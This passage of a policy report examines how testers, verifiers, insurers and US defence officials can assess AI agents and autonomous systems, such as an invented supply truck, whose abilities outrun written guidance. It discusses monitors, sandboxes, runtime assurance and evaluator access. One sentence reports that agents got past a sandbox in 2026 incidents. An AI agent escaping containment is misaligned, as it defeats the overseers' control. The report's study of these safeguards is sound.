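Suppose two verifiers each find nine of ten familiar faults, but one finds eight of ten recent faults and the other finds two. A trial with only familiar faults would rate them equally. Adding recent faults shows which verifier has fallen behind, provided the overseer's staff know enough to prepare those cases. If the overseer reuses old cases, it will fall behind along with the verifier.

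Cheaper warning signs can help an overseer decide whom to test:

- The verifier's methods have not changed since its last annual report.
- Nearly every system passes, including systems that other verifiers have failed.
- Approved systems have accidents of a kind that the verifier never tested for.

None of these is proof. Methods may stay the same because they still work, and systems may pass often because they are good. California's annual reports could reveal unchanged methods, but the law lets verifiers redact trade secrets and security information, and those redactions may hide the details that matter.

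### Insurers as standard-setters

Insurers have a financial reason to want strict tests, because they pay when an insured system causes a loss. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers consider which standards a customer has passed when deciding whether to offer cover. They could also base prices partly on performance tests, since past claims are of little use for judging new agents. Many commercial policies are renewed every year, which gives insurers a regular chance to ask for newer tests.

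Insurers first have to know what they are covering. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that do not mention it. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

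An insurer that does understand the risk may exclude it instead of writing a test for it, and some have begun excluding it. Exclusion is more tempting when customers depend on a few suppliers, because one defect could cause claims from many of them at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments.

Policy limits also weaken the incentive to test for the worst disasters. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of it. Like verifiers, insurers compete for customers, so they can face the same pressure to be lenient. They can do even less for military systems, because the US government generally bears its own losses.

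Insurers are therefore better placed to reward the use of good standards than to decide alone what those standards should require. The report gives the industry a larger role, which is unsurprising because many of its contributors work in insurance.

### The costs of frequent revision

When a test changes often, a reader cannot tell whether a vehicle that scores 75% on the April edition is worse than a predecessor that scored 80% on the January edition. Testers can run both vehicles on both editions, but this doubles the number of tests, and the older vehicle may no longer exist in its original form. They can also keep some tasks the same in every edition, but those tasks are the most likely to leak into training data, and vehicles will eventually score near the maximum on them.

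Frequent revision also adds compliance work. Suppose that a full set of trials takes eight weeks and that every new edition requires a repeat. A programme would spend eight weeks a year on trials if editions were yearly, but 32 if they were quarterly, leaving 20 weeks to fix what the trials found. Small companies would find this hardest. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that the number of overlapping standards and similar documents was already overwhelming.

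Frequent revision also takes expert time, which some participants have much less of than others. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with standards work. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. If a committee meets four times as often, only the first group can keep up, so faster revision can give the companies whose systems are being tested more influence over the rules. Public grants for independent participants would reduce this effect, but Roberts and Ziosi report that such grants are rare.

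A standing team can avoid much of the cost by checking the guidance more often than it revises it. Every quarter, it could review the latest scores, incidents and capabilities and publish a short notice on whether each clause still works. It would issue a new edition only when a trigger was met or a check found a fault, and programmes would repeat only the trials the change affected. A government technical institute with its own budget would suit this work better than a committee of volunteers or a verifier that depends on the companies it assesses. The department or standards body responsible for the duty would keep control of it, and a separate overseer would test the verifiers.

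## What can testers do before the guidance catches up?

Even a team that reviews its guidance every quarter will sometimes have to test an ability that no clause covers. It can wait for a new clause, or it can test as well as possible and let an official decide on incomplete evidence. Section 3.7 of the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook warns that both choices carry risk, since late guidance may keep useful systems out of service and deployment may get ahead of the ability to test.

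### Waiting or going ahead

One reason to wait is that every truck with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a bad driver crashes only one truck. The Department of Defense notes in the guidebook that many high-consequence failures occur very rarely, so a few weeks without one show little about whether a system is safe. Units also come to depend on a system once they have it, as the US Army did with the Patriot's automatic mode.

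Waiting for guidance also does harm, especially where no other system meets the need. A base with no defence against drones remains exposed while officials draft a test procedure, and the drones may have changed by the time the procedure is ready. The department lists outdated systems among the risks of slow testing. It also accepts that complex autonomous systems often cannot be tested completely before deployment, so a rule to wait for complete evidence would keep some of them out of service permanently.

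Testers can reduce both dangers with methods that do not need a list of expected abilities. An invented example, an uncrewed truck that carries supplies along mapped roads, shows what each method would find. After a software update, the truck can leave a blocked road and drive across a field, which neither its developer nor its testers expected.

### Testing throughout a system's life

Traditionally, the contractor tests a military system first, then government developmental testers, then operational testers, and each stage supports a particular decision. The department wants testing to start in early research and continue after the system enters service (guidebook section 4.1.1). Engineers may update software weekly or even daily, so a few large trials would miss most versions.

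The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires some of this for the systems it covers, through duties that don't depend on predicting a particular ability. Operational testing must keep pace with the development of the AI model. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment. Testers must also record unexpected outcomes and detect when the data a system encounters in service begin to drift.

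A fleet in service can also supply more evidence than trials can. To show with 95% confidence that the truck fails on no more than one trip in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trips without a failure. A hundred trucks making one trip a day would take 300 days. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, the fleet will probably have about three failures in that time, with real cargo and people nearby. If the trucks are updated weekly, each version makes only 700 trips, and even 700 trips without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about one in 230.

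Evidence from earlier versions still counts if the update did not change the relevant behaviour. The department therefore recommends isolating safety-critical code, so that testers can examine changes to other code less closely. For example, old test results for isolated, unchanged braking software remain useful, though less so if the brakes respond to a vision model that has changed.

Monitoring would not reveal the truck's new ability until a road was blocked. It also costs money after the development budget has been spent. The department acknowledges that contracts may not provide for continuous testing and that current policy does not always support it.

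AI agents can do harm even before release, as the 2026 incidents showed. Some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

### Looking for behaviour that nobody listed

An ordinary test plan starts from requirements, so it rarely covers abilities that nobody required. Experimentation, as the guidebook uses the term, starts from a question. The Department of Defense suggests test objectives that begin "Explore the", and it allows the success criteria to change along the way. A team exploring how the truck handles obstacles might block the road and see the truck drive into the field. The team would miss this ability if it blocked only roads with ditches on both sides. One surprising trip would not show how reliably the truck drives off road, so testers would still need conventional trials.

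In adversarial testing, people or software try to make the system fail. Once testers know that the truck can leave the road, they might place obstacles to lure it into soft ground. This can show how an enemy would exploit an ability that looked purely useful. But the result depends on how well the testers imitate the enemy, and a more inventive opponent may still trap the truck where they failed.

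Differential testing, which the Department of Defense manual names as an example of an advanced method, compares similar programs and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. Testers could adapt it to compare two versions of the same program. Suppose they replay 5,000 recorded trips through the old and new truck software, and the chosen routes differ on 130. They would need to examine only those 130 and wouldn't have to specify the right routes in advance. The comparison would miss errors that both versions make. It would also miss the off-road ability if none of the recorded trips included a blocked road.

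Automated search is useful when there are too many conditions to try by hand. One kind of tool looks for outliers, which are results far from the usual ones. Another looks for boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. Suppose the truck can cross gentle slopes but rolls over at some angle below 30 degrees. Testing every tenth of a degree in simulation would take 300 runs. Nine runs are enough if each one halves the range where the boundary could be. Testers can then run their expensive real trials near that angle.

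The shortcut assumes there is only one boundary. If the software also mishandles slopes of about eight degrees, the search may never test them. Search tools can only vary what the simulation contains. If it contains nothing but roads, a million runs will not show how the truck crosses a field. Testers can therefore use this method without a list of abilities, but they still need a good list of conditions.

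Careful analysis can find problems before any trial. In a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, summarised by the Department of Defense, a team of experts analysed an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its flight tests. They examined how a command from a person or the software could be unsafe, for example by coming too late or lasting too long. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. In some cases, the procedures for handing control between the person and the software were ambiguous. This is a single case, and the department cautions that the quality of such an analysis depends on the experts who do it. But it is good evidence that a system can pass every required check with many hazards still undiscovered.

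### Restricting a system while testers learn about it

Testers do not have to find every new ability if they can limit the damage. Runtime assurance puts a simpler, predictable program around the autonomous software. This outer program monitors the system and takes over if the system approaches an unsafe state. It works with any algorithm that connects to it correctly, because it checks what the system does rather than how it decides.

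The program could stop the truck whenever it left the mapped road or tilted too far. If its log showed two interventions per 1,000 kilometres before the update and 40 afterwards, testers would know that the truck's behaviour had changed, even if they did not yet know why. The program's protection would also let them try riskier experiments.

Such a program cannot prevent harm that occurs while the system stays within its limits. The truck might stay on the road but take the same quiet lane every day, making an ambush easy to plan. The department calls defining the limits a significant challenge, partly because they have many dimensions. A safe speed, for example, depends on the slope, the surface and the load together. The takeover can also be dangerous, since a truck that stops for safety may stop on a railway crossing. For AI agents, the closest equivalents are sandboxes and monitoring,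 and the 2026 incidents showed that agents can get past a sandbox. Testers therefore have to test the restriction as well as the system.

The manual also has testers support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. Doing so would be a quick remedy for the truck, unless commanders had already planned routes that depend on crossing fields.

Certification can also restrict a system. Under task-based certification, officials approve a system for particular tasks, much as a human operator qualifies step by step. The truck might first be certified for mapped roads in daylight. Off-road driving would remain forbidden until testers had examined it, even though nobody foresaw that ability when they wrote the certificate.

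This works only if the certificate states the conditions as well as the task. A certificate that says only "to deliver supplies to the forward base" would cover the trip across the field. Certifying tasks separately can also miss problems that arise when a system combines them. A truck certified to follow a lead vehicle and to steer around obstacles might follow the leader around an obstacle and into oncoming traffic. With twelve tasks, testers would have 66 pairs to check, and a general-purpose AI agent can do far more than twelve tasks.

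### Setting an alert level

Some new abilities arrive gradually, and testers can allow for growth between tests. They first choose a level of concern, at which the system would need stronger safeguards. They then set a lower alert level, so that a system cannot pass from below the alert to above the level of concern before anyone can act. The calculation is like the one for a review trigger, with the time between tests added. If ability doubles every T months, tests take place every R months and it takes S months to test the system and put safeguards in place, the alert level is

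alert level = level of concern / 2^((R + S)/T)

Suppose the level of concern for an AI agent is a time horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and testers retest the agent every six months. If they can act immediately, S is zero and the agent can improve by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. The alert level is therefore about 5.7 hours. An agent with a 5.5-hour horizon would raise no alert and would reach about 15.6 hours by the next test, just under the level of concern.

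| Time between tests | Time to test and act | Margin | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.7 | 9.5 hours |
| 6 months | None | 2.8 | 5.7 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.8 | 3.4 hours |
| 12 months | None | 8 | 2 hours |

Testing more often allows a smaller margin and so fewer false alarms.

The margin must also cover errors in the estimates. If a test might understate the horizon by half, testers should halve the alert level again, from 5.7 hours to about 2.8. If the doubling time falls to two months, tests run every six months need an eightfold margin. The guidebook recommends plotting failures or incorrect decisions over time to predict when a system will be good enough for service, and testers could use similar curves to estimate T. But the department warns that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment.

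A margin does not help when an ability arrives all at once. The truck became able to leave the road in a single update, so there was no trend to extrapolate. To catch such changes, testers need to test after each update as well as on fixed dates.

### Conditional approval

After testers gather evidence, an official still has to decide whether people may use the system. One option is to approve it for a limited time, under stated conditions. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that applies this approach to counter-drone systems, which detect, track or stop hostile drones. Not all of these systems are autonomous, but the approval problem is similar.

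According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, so operators can use a system while others finish the longer-term paperwork. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an approval authority has not responded within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

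The memorandum also requires officials to use relevant test results and approvals from other services or agencies to speed up their own decisions. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that the task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

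In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance. In it, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), he tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The corrections concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

Testers have good reason to count delay as a risk. Suppose a new jammer would prevent two damaging drone incidents a month, but testers want three more months to look for a flaw that could disrupt nearby aircraft. Waiting would allow six incidents that the jammer would have prevented. If an aircraft accident would be as bad as 100 incidents, the wait is worthwhile only if it has more than a 6% chance of preventing one. With a new capability, nobody may know whether the chance is 1% or 20%. But officials can limit the possible harm by first approving the jammer only for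 bases far from airports. If the worst likely accident there is as bad as ten incidents, the wait would need more than a 60% chance of preventing it, which makes early use much easier to defend.

Signed refusals could also help the people who write guidance. If ten officials reject similar systems because of the same clause, the task force will have a record of where the guidance hinders useful work. The task force might also discover a danger the requesters overlooked.

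The main weakness is that refusing takes more effort than approving. Neither ExecutiveGov's summary nor the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, mentions a signed explanation for approvals. A busy official may therefore approve a doubtful system to avoid explaining a refusal. The release also gives no measure of "manageable" risk, although it rules out compromising the safety of the public or service members. Requiring an equally detailed reason for every decision would remove the imbalance without slowing approvals much.

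The rule against repeated safety reviews depends on recognising a material change, which is hard when the new ability is unforeseen. A programme might describe the truck's update as a better route planner and learn about the field only later. Sharing test results has a similar problem. A jammer tested in an empty desert may behave differently beside a city airport, so officials need to compare the test conditions as well as the model number.

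Time limits can fail as well. Suppose an official approves 20 trucks for 90 days, and each makes two trips a day. If none of the 3,600 trips ends in failure, the official can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,200. If full approval requires one in 10,000, collecting the evidence would take 750 days. When the 90 days end, units that already rely on the trucks will ask the official to extend the approval without that evidence. A better approval would state from the start how much evidence the trial period can supply, who must collect it and which events would end the approval early. It would lapse unless somebody made a new case for it.

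### Limits on testers in 2026

All of this takes time, access and money. Some testers of AI models told Axios that companies were giving them days instead of weeks before a release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a few days is too short even for that. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, with a cap on use, so they may not be able to run a large test in the time they have.

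Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, before computing and staff. The benchmark can no longer use a flaw once somebody publishes it.

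Testers' access to new models depends largely on the companies' goodwill and sometimes on governments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. ITPro also relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share newer models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

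Access improved for a few organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their task, assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The agreements provide some of the earlier testing that evaluators had asked for.

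The terms still limit what outsiders will learn. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

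There are also few evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled answer about who should pay them. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator about an unexpected ability.

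More time and money would not remove every difficulty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it is very hard to make test results informative about settings that were not tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, added that a group of interacting agents has many more sources of variation than a single model.

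A tester with three days therefore has to choose what to test. Comparing the new version with the old one is a sensible start, because it takes little effort and shows what has changed. The tester can then concentrate adversarial testing on those changes. Apollo plans to state in its reports which questions it could not assess, and such a list is even more important in a short evaluation. An official could use it to set the conditions of an interim approval, for example by keeping the truck on mapped roads until somebody has tested it in a field.
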